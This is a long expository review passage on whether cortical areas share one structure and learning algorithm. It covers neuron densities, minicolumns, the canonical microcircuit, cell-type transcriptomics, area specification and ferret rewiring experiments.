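Neuron density in the mouse cortex doesn't change steadily from front to back either, because the areas on both sides of the visual cortex are sparse. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that outside the visual areas, an area's volume rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and that the visual areas are much denser than this rule predicts. When they also considered thickness and neurons per square millimetre, the 18 areas fell into three clusters, which they called visual, sensory and, tentatively, associative.

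The same laboratory had just reported a similar result in a human. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman's brain into 101 slices and counted the nuclei. The cortex at the back of the head followed one relation between volume and neuron number, and the rest, including the prefrontal cortex, followed another. The study used one brain, and most slices contained several areas, so the result can't show whether neighbouring areas differ.

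### How far the counts conflict

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. Young, Collins and Kaas (2013), in *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates*, report that V1 in galagos has about five times as many neurons per gram of tissue as motor cortex. Under a square millimetre of surface, they found 182,208 neurons in V1 and 68,742 in motor cortex, a ratio of 2.7, which is very close to the exception for V1 that Rockel and colleagues described in 1980. Rockel's group never claimed that density was constant, and if areas of different thickness have equal numbers of neurons under each square millimetre, the thicker ones must be less dense.

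The choice of sampling sites accounts for more of it. Rockel and colleagues took small blocks from a handful of places, while the fractionator studies covered the whole sheet. Cahalane's ramp gets steeper towards the back, with the visual cortex typically at the top, so much of the fivefold range lies in or near the area that Rockel's group had set aside. In galagos and baboons, Collins and colleagues cut pieces of roughly equal size without following the borders between areas. A piece that straddled the edge of V1 would average the two sides, making a sharp step look like a slope. Cahalane and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling was too coarse to show that edge, and they compare the ramp to the overall pitch of a staircase with distinct steps.

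Rockel's strip gives too high a count if the section is slanted and too low a count if the stain is weak. The fractionator avoids both problems, but to get neurons per square millimetre, researchers must also know the surface area of each piece. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took their surface areas from a printed atlas instead of measuring them in their own mice. They also lost about a third of the cells during dissection, and corrected for this by multiplying the counts for all areas in a given mouse by the same factor, between 1.32 and 1.48. If small or awkwardly shaped areas lost more than their share, their corrected densities would be too low. That could exaggerate the range of densities, though only very uneven losses could produce all of it.

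The counts in cats are harder to reconcile. Nicholas Swindale's *Is the cerebral cortex modular?* (1990) cites figures by Beaulieu and Colonnier of 44,300 neurons per square millimetre in motor cortex, 59,100 in the second visual area and 78,400 in V1. Rockel and colleagues had found almost no difference between these three areas. A uniform correction for shrinkage can't remove the disagreement, because it would change all three figures by the same proportion. Young and colleagues cite a study of rats that also found significant differences between areas, with motor cortex again the lowest of those compared.

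The evidence outside V1 favours real differences between areas, perhaps twofold or a little more, but Carlo and Stevens's replication is a good reason to keep the question open. Constancy across species is doubtful too. In motor cortex, Young and colleagues found about 90,000 neurons per square millimetre in a baboon and 55,000 in a chimpanzee. However, they had only one chimpanzee, and their three galagos varied so much that the standard deviation was more than half the mean.

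### Equal numbers of unequal cells

Even an accurate cell count doesn't show how neurons differ in size. Guy Elston and colleagues filled individual pyramidal cells with dye, traced their dendrites (the branches that receive signals), and counted the spines, tiny knobs on the dendrites where most excitatory signals arrive. In monkeys, pyramidal cells in V1 are small and have relatively few spines. In progressively higher visual areas, the cells tend to branch more and have more spines, and those in the prefrontal cortex are among the largest and most heavily spined.

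Cahalane and colleagues found indirect support for this in their four monkey species. The cell bodies in layers 2 and 3 get larger towards the front, significantly so in three species, and larger cell bodies usually go with longer branches. Longer branches take up more space, which probably helps explain why neurons are more spread out at the front.

A prefrontal neuron with many more spines than a V1 neuron can receive many more inputs, so two strips of 110 neurons could differ greatly in how much information each cell combines. Rockel and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that the cells need not be identical in form even where their numbers and proportions are. Cells could still share a common operation, since they could apply the same rule to ten inputs or to a thousand. But the difference counts against any version of structural uniformity in which the areas contain the same parts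 in the same sizes.

### Whether the column is a unit

Rockel and colleagues chose a strip 30 micrometres wide partly because that was about the width of the smallest functional column then known. They suggested that the 110 neurons they counted might make up such a column, but called the idea conjectural. Swindale pointed out that the counts can't support it. If the number of neurons under each square millimetre is constant, strips of any fixed width contain equal numbers. A strip 15 micrometres wide would hold 55 neurons and one 60 micrometres wide would hold 220, and the counts give no reason to treat any of these widths as the natural unit. The figure of roughly a hundred neurons per minicolumn depends on the width the researchers picked.

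Evidence for a natural unit has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the vertical rows of cell bodies visible in stained sections, 30 to 50 micrometres apart. Swindale thought the rows might be a side effect of how the long upper dendrites of pyramidal cells run towards the surface in bundles. The bundles may push the cell bodies into lines even if the cells in each line don't work as a group.

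In *Microcolumns in the cerebral cortex*, Edward Jones (2000) compared several vertical structures and found that they don't match. In human temporal cortex, physicists and neurologists had measured rows of about 11 neurons repeating every 80 micrometres. The dendrite bundles in monkey V1 are about 31 micrometres across and collect branches from around 142 cells. The output fibres of certain inhibitory cells form other bundles, which are only 10 micrometres wide and don't coincide with the dendrite bundles. A single fibre arriving from the thalamus spreads over at least 600 micrometres in monkeys, enough to span many of these rows or bundles.

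Recordings from living animals gave the minicolumn some support. Jones reports that one group found vertical strands about 50 micrometres wide in the touch cortex of cats and monkeys. All the neurons in a strand responded to nearly the same patch of skin, and the patch jumped unpredictably from one strand to the next. The evidence from visual cortex is weaker. Hubel and Wiesel saw neurons' preferred tilt change in steps of about 10 degrees in monkeys but couldn't exclude a smooth change, and another group found considerable scatter within a single vertical track in cats. Jones concluded that it was still unclear whether minicolumns are basic units everywhere, though he and many others liked the idea.

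Comparisons between species have made a fixed unit less likely. In *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, Wallace, Zobay and colleagues (2022) identified minicolumns in V1 by long vertical bundles of insulated nerve fibres. Humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and guinea pigs had these bundles, but mice, rats, ferrets, pigs and a hedgehog had only shorter ones. Chimpanzees and gorillas had more than 1,200 bundles per square millimetre, and humans had between 314 and 422. Rockel and colleagues had found nearly the same number of neurons per strip in chimpanzee and human V1, so the number of neurons per bundle must differ about threefold or more. The human tissue came from two older men and had spent years in formalin, which may have affected the comparison. Wallace and colleagues also found that the estimated total number of bundles in V1 correlates closely with how sharply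 a species sees. This supports the idea that the bundles matter, though animals with sharper sight may have more of almost everything in V1.

Researchers disagree about the size of the wider column. Swindale notes that Mountcastle put it at 500 to 1,000 micrometres across, while the neuroscientists János Szentágothai and John Eccles put it at 200 to 300, making their column between 3 and 25 times smaller in area. Measurements within one area don't settle the question, because different features repeat at different intervals. In monkey V1, the favoured eye changes in a cycle of about 800 micrometres and the favoured tilt in a cycle of about 570, while patches rich in a metabolic enzyme repeat every 250 to 350. In cat V1, the cycle for tilt is longer than the cycle for eye, but in the cat's second visual area it is shorter. If the cortex were built from one repeating block, these cycles should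 fit together.

The word "column" also suggests the wrong shape. According to da Costa and Martin, the name had already stuck by the time Hubel and Wiesel discovered that their columns in monkey V1 were swirling slabs. Da Costa and Martin also traced individual neurons in cat V1, where a typical pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 makes contacts over a patch about 600 micrometres wide around its body. That is wide enough to reach cells that prefer lines at right angles to the ones it prefers. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, a 2026 paper that asks whether neuroscientists should retire the term "cortical column", cites a similar problem for the minicolumn. In its example, about 90 per cent of the synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres away from the minicolumn.

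Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed fifty years of this research and reached what they called the disappointing realization that "the column may have no function". Their later paper, *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns* (Adams and Horton, 2006), shows why they doubted that columns have a function. Some squirrel monkeys have ocular dominance columns, the alternating bands of V1 that favour one eye or the other, and others don't. If these bands were important for sight, monkeys without them should see differently. This is a strong argument about ocular dominance columns, but it has little bearing on Mountcastle's original columns in touch cortex. The safest conclusion is that neurons above and below one another often respond to similar things, and that nobody has found a block with edges that repeats across the whole cortex.

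The one-algorithm hypothesis is compatible with columns that vary. Swindale suggested that they vary because the cortex stores information in its structure, and different areas store different things. A few simple rules would then produce different patterns when acting on signals from the eyes and from the ears. He mentioned experiments in which cats that grew up without seeing, for instance, vertical bars with the left eye did not develop cortical columns for that combination. The lack of a repeating column is a bigger problem for Mountcastle's hope that researchers could understand the cortex by working out one small module and then multiplying. They would first have to decide where a module ends, and the answer might differ between V1 and A1.

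### What a count can settle

Jones and Rakic (2010) write in *Radial Columns in Cortical Architecture* that what a brain structure does depends on its mix of neurons and on their connections, both within the structure and with the rest of the brain. A cell count leaves out nearly all of this. For example, the count for a group of 110 neurons would be the same whether they were wired to add the signals from neighbouring patches of skin or to find the difference between them.

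Unequal cell counts are also weak evidence of different operations. Rockel and colleagues counted almost two and a half times as many neurons per strip in a macaque's V1 as in a cat's, yet both animals have the tilt-preferring cells that Hubel and Wiesel found. The extra neurons may let the macaque do similar work in finer detail.

The counts are more informative about how the cortex grows. The fractionator studies found that neuron number changes gradually across the cortex or falls into two or three zones, rather than taking an unrelated value in each area. A gradual change requires little more than a rule for when to stop making neurons. This makes it more plausible that the genome's instructions for placing cells are short, though their learning rule could still be long. Rockel and colleagues also made preliminary counts in the hippocampus and the olfactory cortex, which lie outside the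 neocortex. Each had its own characteristic number of neurons, which stayed the same across species. A constant count may therefore be a common result of brain development, including in regions that Mountcastle's principle was never meant to cover.

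## Circuits, cell types and gene activity compared across areas

Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge (1989) argued in *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex* that one basic circuit repeats many times in every cortical area. This is the best-known proposal for how all cortical areas might connect their neurons. They derived the circuit from the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), which anatomists at the time knew better than any other piece of cortex.

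### A circuit from the cat's visual cortex

The group inserted fine glass electrodes into single neurons of anesthetized cats and gave a brief electric shock to the fibres that run from the thalamus to V1. A shock is a cruder stimulus than an image, but researchers can use it in any area, even one where nobody knows what the cells normally respond to. All 53 neurons showed a short excitation, then 100 to 200 milliseconds of inhibition, during which they stopped firing. The group later located 20 of the neurons by staining them. Inhibition peaked after about 28 milliseconds on average in the deep layers (5 and 6), but took more than 100 in the upper layers (2 and 3).

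Douglas and colleagues then looked for the simplest computer model that would respond in the same way. Their best version has three populations, each represented by one average cell: the deep pyramidal cells, the upper pyramidal cells together with the excitatory cells of layer 4, and the inhibitory cells. One population's effect on another is the product of the first population's firing rate, the strength of the coupling between the two, and the gap between the second population's voltage and the voltage at which that kind of synapse has no further effect. They adjusted the coupling strengths until the model matched the recordings.

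In this circuit, a signal from the thalamus excites all three populations, though it excites the deep pyramidal cells only weakly. The pyramidal cells excite one another, which amplifies the signal. They also excite the inhibitory cells, which damp the pyramidal cells and keep their activity from growing unchecked. To fit the recordings, fast inhibition had to be four times as strong in the deep layers as in the upper ones, which is why the deep cells stop firing sooner.

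The model also predicted that blocking the fast inhibition would barely change the initial excitation from the thalamus but would increase the later excitation from other cortical cells. Douglas and colleagues saw this pattern when they applied a blocking drug, bicuculline, to the neurons they were recording from.

A simplified calculation shows how much a loop like this can amplify its input. Suppose each unit of activity in the pyramidal cells produces a further *a* units through the loop, where *a* is less than 1. One unit of input from the thalamus then leads to a total of 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + …, or 1/(1 − *a*). If *a* is 0.8, the total is 5, and four-fifths of the excitation comes from the cortex. If *a* reaches 1, the activity grows without limit unless inhibition reduces it.

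Synapse counts support the idea that the thalamus starts the activity and the cortex supplies most of it. Estimates of the thalamus's share of excitatory synapses in layer 4 of cat V1 have ranged from 5 to 28 per cent, but Douglas and Martin (2007), in *Mapping the Matrix*, explain why the low figure is probably right. At 5 per cent, about 200 of the roughly 4,000 excitatory synapses on an excitatory cell in that layer would come from the thalamus. Simulations suggest that around 100 of these are enough to make the cell fire if active at the same moment. Researchers have made similar estimates for the touch cortex of rodents.

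### What the upper and deep layers might do

The 1989 model reproduces the timing of a response but does not explain the circuit's function. Douglas and Martin (2004), in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex*, tried to explain it, starting from a route that Charles Gilbert and Torsten Wiesel had traced through cat V1 two decades earlier. Signals from the thalamus arrive in layer 4, whose excitatory cells send their output up to layers 2 and 3. The route then goes down to layer 5, on to layer 6, and back to layer 4.

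On their account, the upper layers sort out ambiguous input, such as a dark line in an image that might be the edge of an object or of a shadow. Groups of upper-layer neurons that fit the same interpretation excite one another, and all the groups compete through inhibitory cells. The group with the most support from the thalamus, neighbouring patches of cortex and other areas becomes the most active, although the others need not fall silent. Modellers call this a soft winner-take-all circuit.

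Layer 5 cells compete in a similar way over the results from the upper layers, and the winners drive the deeper brain structures involved in action. Some layer 5 cells also send signals back to the upper layers, pushing them towards interpretations that agree with the output already under way. Others act through layer 6 on the layers that receive thalamic input.

Douglas and Martin call this a "tentative hypothesis". It describes one operation for the whole cortex, and is much more specific than adding up inputs and firing at a threshold. However, it contains no rule for how synapses change with experience, which is what the one-algorithm hypothesis is about.

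Some evidence suggests that the circuit exists outside the cat's V1. Douglas and Martin report the same main routes between layers in the auditory and motor cortex of primates and, from more limited data, in the touch cortex of rodents. The balance of excitation and inhibition also looks stable across areas. Inhibitory synapses make up 10 to 20 per cent of all synapses wherever anatomists have counted them. One study found 11.5 per cent in part of the human temporal cortex and 10.7 per cent in the hindlimb area of the rat cortex.

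The 2007 paper describes a simulation in which Jakob Heinzle and colleagues took the circuit measured in cat V1, changed a few details, and got it to perform the function of the monkey's frontal eye fields, a prefrontal area that helps direct the gaze. The simulation shows that one circuit design can serve two very different purposes, but not that monkeys use this design, because other circuits might also perform the task.

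The cortical circuit has still not been fully mapped. In 2007, Douglas and Martin wrote that nobody had a complete diagram of the connections between cell types for even one cortical area. In the most thorough attempt, Tom Binzegger and colleagues tried to identify the source of every synapse in cat V1. They could not account for about 90 per cent of the synapses in layer 1 and 40 per cent of those in layer 6. Many of these probably come from distant cortical areas and other parts of the brain.

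The data also didn't yet justify the word "canonical". Douglas and colleagues suggested repeating their shock test in other areas but hadn't done so, and they cited Rockel's cell counts as a reason to expect a common circuit. Anyone who cites both the counts and the 1989 circuit as evidence that areas are alike is therefore partly using the counts twice.

### Areas that depart from the pattern

Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd defended a looser version in their 2015 review "The neocortical circuit: themes and variations". They argued that cortical neurons fall into a few main classes, and that each class has much the same connections in every area, with variations that suit the information the area handles. They compared this to serial homology, in which repeated body parts, such as vertebrae, share a plan but differ in detail.

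In the same year, Sarah Beul and Claus Hilgetag objected to using V1 as the model area because it is an extreme case, with very dense cells and unusually distinct layers. Large parts of the cortex, especially towards the front, have a faint layer 4 or none, so a route that begins in layer 4 can't apply to them unchanged. Beul and Hilgetag used rodent studies to piece together a separate circuit for such cortex, which differs mainly in having weaker inhibition between layers. The 1989 model could accommodate the weaker inhibition with a new coupling number, but the missing input layer is harder to accommodate.

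Even two areas with an obvious layer 4 can differ. *Layer 4 of mouse neocortex differs in cell types and circuit organization* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2019) compared V1 with somatosensory cortex in mice. Nearly all the excitatory cells in layer 4 of V1 were pyramidal, while most of those in somatosensory cortex were star-shaped and lacked the long upward branch of a pyramidal cell. One class of inhibitory cell also had a different form in each area, and it received excitation from its layer 4 neighbours in somatosensory cortex but not in V1. Both are primary sensory areas in the same species, so the finding is a problem for the view that local wiring is identical everywhere.

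The mixture of inhibitory cells also varies between areas. Anatomists often sort these cells by the calcium-binding protein they contain. According to figures that Douglas and Martin collected, 14 per cent of inhibitory cells in macaque V1 contain one such protein, calretinin, compared with 45 per cent in prefrontal cortex. These proteins don't correspond neatly to the cells' shapes or connections, so it isn't clear how different the two circuits are.

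Wiring reconstructions could settle such questions more directly. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched films. They then sliced the tissue, photographed it with electron microscopes, and used software to trace the cells' branches from slice to slice.

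The volume includes parts of V1 and three neighbouring visual areas. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that excitatory neurons in it with similar responses tend to connect with one another, both within and between areas. The areas therefore share a wiring rule, and it is roughly what would result if synapses grew stronger between neurons that are often active together. But many learning rules have that effect. All four areas also serve vision, so the data can't show whether auditory or prefrontal cortex follows the same wiring rule.

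### Sorting neurons by their active genes

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but different kinds of cell use different ones. When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it, and researchers can now measure these copies in thousands of single cells. A computer then groups cells with similar patterns of gene activity into types. This method distinguishes cell types much more finely than microscopy does, and it doesn't depend on an anatomist's judgement about cell shapes.

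Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, compared mouse V1 with the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), which helps plan movements and lies near the opposite end of the cortex. They analysed 14,249 cells from V1 and 9,573 from ALM, typically detecting about 9,500 active genes in each cell. The cells fell into 133 types: 56 excitatory, 61 inhibitory and 16 non-neuronal.

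The inhibitory neurons were almost the same in both areas. Only two inhibitory types were exclusive to V1, and none were exclusive to ALM. Between V1 and ALM cells of the same inhibitory type, a median of 2 genes differed in activity, and never more than 19. By contrast, 51 of the 56 excitatory types were found mainly in one area. Even between the best-matched pairs of excitatory types, a median of 78 genes differed in activity, by a factor of eight on average.

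Development probably explains the contrast. Inhibitory neurons form outside the embryonic cortex and migrate into it, whereas excitatory neurons form beneath the part of the cortex where they will end up. An excitatory neuron can therefore acquire the characteristics of its area from the start.

The excitatory types still belong to the same broad families in both areas. Tasic and colleagues injected tracers into other parts of the brain to find where neurons send their output. V1 and ALM both have cells that project to other cortical areas, cells that project to the brainstem and other deep structures, cells that project to the thalamus, and cells that project only nearby. *Cell-type specific transcriptomic signatures of neocortical circuit organization*, a later analysis of the same data, found that gene activity differs more between families than between areas, in both excitatory and inhibitory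 neurons. This fits Harris and Shepherd's picture of a common plan with local changes.

Human cortex shows the same pattern, and V1 again stands out. In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in cell nuclei from eight areas, chosen to cover the range of cortical structure from sharply layered sensory cortex to areas with weak layers. All eight contained the same 24 broad subclasses of cell, but the proportions of the excitatory subclasses varied widely.

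Much of the variation runs from the front of the cortex to the back, as it does for cell counts. Some of the excitatory cell types in V1's thick layer 4 occur in no other sampled area, so V1 differs in the kinds of cell it contains as well as in their number. A circuit derived from V1 may therefore not apply to the whole cortex, although most of what anatomists know about cortical circuits comes from V1.

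V1 and ALM are so far apart that comparing only these two areas could make a gradual change look like a division into separate categories. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* cites later work on mice that sampled the areas in between and found a gradual transition. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, mapped the whole mouse cortex. Their method reads RNA in brain slices, which preserves each cell's position. They measured 104 genes, chosen to distinguish cell types, in 10.3 million cells from nine mice. About 4.2 million of the cells were in the cortex.

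In the first brain mapped, no excitatory cell type was confined to one area, and a typical type appeared in six to twelve of the 37 areas. Areas differed in their mixture of types, and a computer could predict from the mixture which area a piece of cortex came from. The mixture often changed abruptly near the borders that anatomists had already drawn. Areas with similar mixtures also tended to be strongly connected to one another.

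Chen's cell types may be broader than Tasic's, because measuring 104 genes allows fewer fine distinctions than measuring thousands. That could explain some of the disagreement about how many types areas share. In both studies, though, areas share the same broad families of neurons but differ in their fine types of excitatory cell, or in the proportions of those types.

### Whether genes or input make an area

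Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1980s about how these differences arise. In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed the protomap hypothesis, which holds that genes specify the areas before any input arrives. On this view, dividing cells deep in the embryonic brain carry a rough map of the future cortex and pass their position on to the neurons they produce. In 1989 Dennis O'Leary set out the rival protocortex hypothesis, which holds that all parts of the young cortex have much the same potential and that incoming fibres, mainly from the thalamus, divide it into areas.

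The protocortex view fits the single-algorithm hypothesis more easily, since it holds that the same tissue becomes visual or auditory depending on its input. But a protomap doesn't rule the hypothesis out. Genes could determine where V1 lies and which fibres reach it, yet leave its learning rule the same as in other areas. Evidence that the early map also gives areas different ways of learning would weaken the hypothesis.

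Experiments with mouse embryos around 2000 disproved the strict form of the protocortex hypothesis. In mice without a working copy of the gene *Emx2*, which is normally most active towards the back of the cortex, the frontal areas expand and the visual areas shrink. Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added extra FGF8, a signalling protein, at the front of the cortex, where the embryo normally makes it, and the borders between areas moved backwards. Adding a second source at the back produced a partial duplicate of an area. These changes begin before the thalamic fibres arrive, so something other than the fibres must start the map.

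Human cortical areas also differ before birth. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, a 2025 atlas of more than 18 million cells from fetal brains, covers eight cortical areas at seven ages. Most areas blend into one another from front to back, but a sharp boundary separates V1 from the next visual area, V2, by the twentieth week of pregnancy. Visual experience can't have created that boundary, but the thalamus might have helped, because its fibres have reached the tissue just below the cortex by then.

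*Cortical Cartography*, a review of this research, describes measurements of gene activity in 11 human cortical areas at 15 ages, from embryo to late adulthood. The areas had distinct patterns during development and grew more alike later, except for V1 and the medial prefrontal cortex. However, the measurements came from ground-up tissue, so averaging could hide a large change in one kind of cell. Tasic's 78 genes suggest that adult areas differ more than the older data implied.

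Chen and colleagues removed both eyes from newborn mice to find out what sensory input contributes, and later compared their cortex with that of littermates with intact eyes. In the eyeless mice, the mixture of cell types in the visual areas shifted towards that of neighbouring areas. The shift stayed within the group of related, strongly connected areas that includes the visual areas. They conclude that sensory input sharpens the differences between areas in such a group.

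This result partly supports both sides. Area identity isn't fixed at birth, since losing the eyes changes the cells that most clearly distinguish one area from another, but the visual areas kept some of their identity. By the time a mouse is born, the thalamic fibres have reached its cortex and the visual system has been producing spontaneous activity, so the experiment doesn't show how V1 would have developed with no input at all. It also measured only which cell types were present, and a neuron that has changed type may still learn in the same way as before.

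The combined evidence suggests that genes lay out the areas roughly and input refines them. This is consistent with one learning algorithm but doesn't require it.

### Different settings or different algorithms

A defender of uniformity can describe nearly all these differences as different settings of the same circuit. In the 1989 circuit, the deep and upper layers follow the same equations with different coupling numbers, and two areas could differ in the same way. Even the connection that Scala's group found only in the somatosensory cortex would have a coupling of zero in V1.

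Small changes in a setting can have large effects. The activity of an isolated neuron might fade within about 10 milliseconds. In a simple loop that returns a fraction *a* of its activity, the fading takes 10/(1 − *a*) milliseconds. With *a* at 0.5 that is 20 milliseconds, which suits an area that has to follow a changing image. With *a* at 0.98 it is half a second, long enough to hold something in mind briefly. Tasic and colleagues mention a difference of just this kind. V1 handles sensory signals on a scale of milliseconds, while ALM has slower activity connected with short-term memory and planning. (Whether the cause is a stronger loop is a separate question. Such a memory would be delicate, since moving *a* from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles its length.)

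A difference in activity between two areas is poor evidence that they use different algorithms. But a model with enough adjustable settings can imitate almost anything, so the hypothesis of one algorithm with different settings is testable only if its supporters specify which settings may vary before they look at a new area. Otherwise they can account for each new difference by adding another setting.

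One useful test would be to build a model from recordings in V1, allow a few named settings to change, and see how well it predicts recordings from ALM that were not used to build it. If changing three or four numbers were enough, that would be good evidence for a shared operation. If the model needed new kinds of connection, or hundreds of new numbers, it would in effect be a different circuit. Heinzle's simulation was a step in this direction, but it showed that the circuit could do the job after some changes, which is an easier test.

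Gene activity doesn't show which learning rule a synapse follows, so researchers would have to measure how synapses change. They can keep slices of cortex alive, make two connected neurons fire at chosen intervals, and measure the change in the synapse between them. They could do this for matching pairs of neurons in V1 and ALM. If the synapses changed in the same pattern but faster in one area, the two areas would probably share a rule with different learning speeds. If the same timing strengthened the synapse in one area and weakened it in the other, that would count against a single rule. The pairs would have to match closely, because synapses within one area don't all follow the same rule. Gene activity could help researchers choose the pairs, and it might also reveal differences in the receptors that help synapses change.

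In an ordinary animal, V1 and ALM also never receive the same signals. A difference in what they have learned could therefore come from their inputs as easily as from their learning algorithms. Rewiring experiments address this problem by sending one area the signals that normally go to another.

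## Rewiring experiments in ferrets and hamsters

Researchers can make nerve fibres from a newborn animal's eyes grow into the pathway that leads to its auditory cortex. Gerald Schneider, Douglas Frost and others developed the method in hamsters in the 1970s and early 1980s. They destroyed the structure where a group of growing fibres would normally end, and cut off part of the usual input to a different structure. The fibres then grew into the second structure. In some hamsters, fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that relays touch, and cells in the somatosensory cortex responded to light.

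Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT extended the method to ferrets in 1988. In a doctoral thesis from that laboratory, *Experimental Retinal Projections to The Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, Angelucci (1996) explains why ferrets suited the work. Their visual system is well developed and much like a cat's, but they are born after about 41 days in the womb, compared with 63 for a cat, so their brains are far less mature at birth. The fibres from a newborn ferret's thalamus are still just below the main part of the cortex and have not yet grown into it.

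### How the surgery redirects the fibres

In a normal ferret, most fibres from the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, go to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) and the superior colliculus. The LGN is the part of the thalamus that relays signals to V1, and the superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards things. Signals from the ears pass through the inferior colliculus, also in the midbrain, and a bundle of fibres carries them on to the medial geniculate nucleus (MGN), the part of the thalamus that relays them to A1.

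On the day the animals were born, Sur's group reduced the superior colliculus and the LGN and cut the bundle leading to the MGN. This removed much of the retinal fibres' usual territory and most of the MGN's usual input, so some retinal fibres grew into the MGN. Angelucci found that the more thoroughly the surgeons cut off the MGN's normal input, the more retinal fibres it received. For the 2000 experiments described below, the group destroyed the superior colliculus and the MGN's inputs but did not need to shrink the LGN.

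The surgeons don't redirect any fibres within the cortex, and the MGN still sends fibres to A1 in much the same pattern as in a normal ferret. A1 therefore receives signals through its usual connections, but the signals now begin in the eye.

The signals that reach the rewired auditory cortex differ somewhat from those V1 normally receives. Most of the rerouted fibres come from W cells, which are retinal cells with slow fibres, while V1 depends mainly on X and Y cells. The fibres also end differently. In the LGN, fibres from the left and right eyes form separate layers. Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues (1997), in *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, found that in the MGN these fibres form scattered clusters instead. In her thesis, Angelucci attributes the separation of the two eyes' inputs to the incoming fibres, and the size and shape of the clusters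 to the MGN, because the clusters match the branches of its existing cells.

### Maps and tuning in the rewired cortex

Many sensory areas contain a map, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on a sense organ. A1 normally maps the cochlea, the organ of the inner ear that sorts sound by frequency along its length, so the map has one dimension, from low to high frequency. Cells along a line at right angles to this axis respond best to roughly the same frequency, and fibres from the thalamus spread widely among them.

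Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1990), in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that A1 in rewired ferrets contained an orderly map of both dimensions of the retina. They attributed the map partly to the ordinary auditory connections and partly to patterns of activity in the retina. Neighbouring points on the retina tend to be active together, so a rule that strengthens synapses between cells that fire at the same time could refine the map along the dimension that the auditory wiring leaves imprecise.

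*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992), from the same group, compared the visual responses of single cells in rewired A1 with those in V1. As in V1, some cells in rewired A1 preferred lines of a particular tilt or movement in a particular direction, and some responded to both eyes. Cells in the MGN responded to round patches of the view through one eye only, whatever the tilt or direction of movement of the stimulus. The preference for tilt must therefore arise in the cortex, as researchers think it largely does in normal animals.

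Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined how these cells are arranged. They exposed the cortex of anesthetized ferrets, showed them striped patterns at four or eight tilts, and used a camera to measure the slight changes in reflected light that accompany neural activity. They imaged A1 in four rewired ferrets and V1 in three normal ones. In two other normal ferrets, A1 gave no measurable visual signal.

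They measured how strongly each cell prefers one tilt by treating its responses as arrows. The length of an arrow is the firing rate, and its direction is twice the angle of the stripes, because a line turned through 180 degrees is the same line again. The arrows are then added together:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Here *r* is the response to stripes at angle *θ*. A cell that fires equally at every angle scores 0, because the arrows cancel, and one that fires at a single angle scores 1. If a cell fires 20 times a second at 0 degrees, 10 times at 45 and at 135, and not at all at 90, it scores 20/40, or 0.5.

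By this measure, Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish 42 cells in rewired A1 from 48 in V1. The two groups also fired at about the same average rate, 14 times a second, and were similarly selective for direction of movement. They got the same result with 31 cells in the anterior field, a neighbouring auditory area. The tuning of individual points in the camera images didn't differ between rewired A1 and V1 either.

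However, the cells were arranged differently in rewired A1 and V1. In V1, cells that prefer the same tilt form small, regularly spaced regions. These regions meet at points called pinwheels, with the preferred tilts arranged around each point like the blades of a fan. Rewired A1 also had pinwheels, but only 1.1 per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in V1. Its regions were larger and less regularly spaced.

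Sharma and colleagues also traced horizontal connections, the fibres that link cells across the upper layers of the cortex. They injected a tracer into one spot and mapped the cells that sent fibres there.

| | Normal A1 | Rewired A1 | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheels per mm² | no visual map | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Extent of the connected cells | 3.2 × 2.4 mm | 4.0 × 2.9 mm | 4.8 × 1.7 mm |
| Long axis of the connected cells | front to back | middle to side | middle to side |
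| Number of separate patches | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Average size of patches | largest | intermediate | smallest |
| Regularity of spacing | lowest | intermediate | highest |

In both V1 and rewired A1, these connections tended to link regions that prefer similar tilts, as one would expect if visual activity had shaped them. But the details are less certain than they appear in the table, because Angelucci had reported in her thesis four years earlier that horizontal connections in rewired A1 were roughly symmetrical, with no consistent long axis. The connections changed in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether they came to point in the same direction as those in V1.

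Sharma and colleagues concluded that a map's layout can vary independently of what its cells respond to. They mention an experiment in which other researchers artificially stimulated the optic nerve of normal ferrets, overriding the natural pattern of activity. Cells in V1 became poorly tuned, but the map looked normal. The stimulation began late in development, which may explain why the map stayed normal. Together, the two experiments suggest that an individual cell's tuning depends heavily on its input, and that the layout of the map depends more on the tissue.

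### What the rewired ferrets did when they saw a light

An animal with visual cells in A1 may not be able to use them. If it can, it might perceive the signals as either sights or sounds. According to the old theory of "labelled lines", activity in a sensory area always produces that area's own kind of sensation, whatever causes the activity. For example, people see flashes when they press on a closed eyelid. If so, a ferret whose eyes feed A1 should perceive light as sound.

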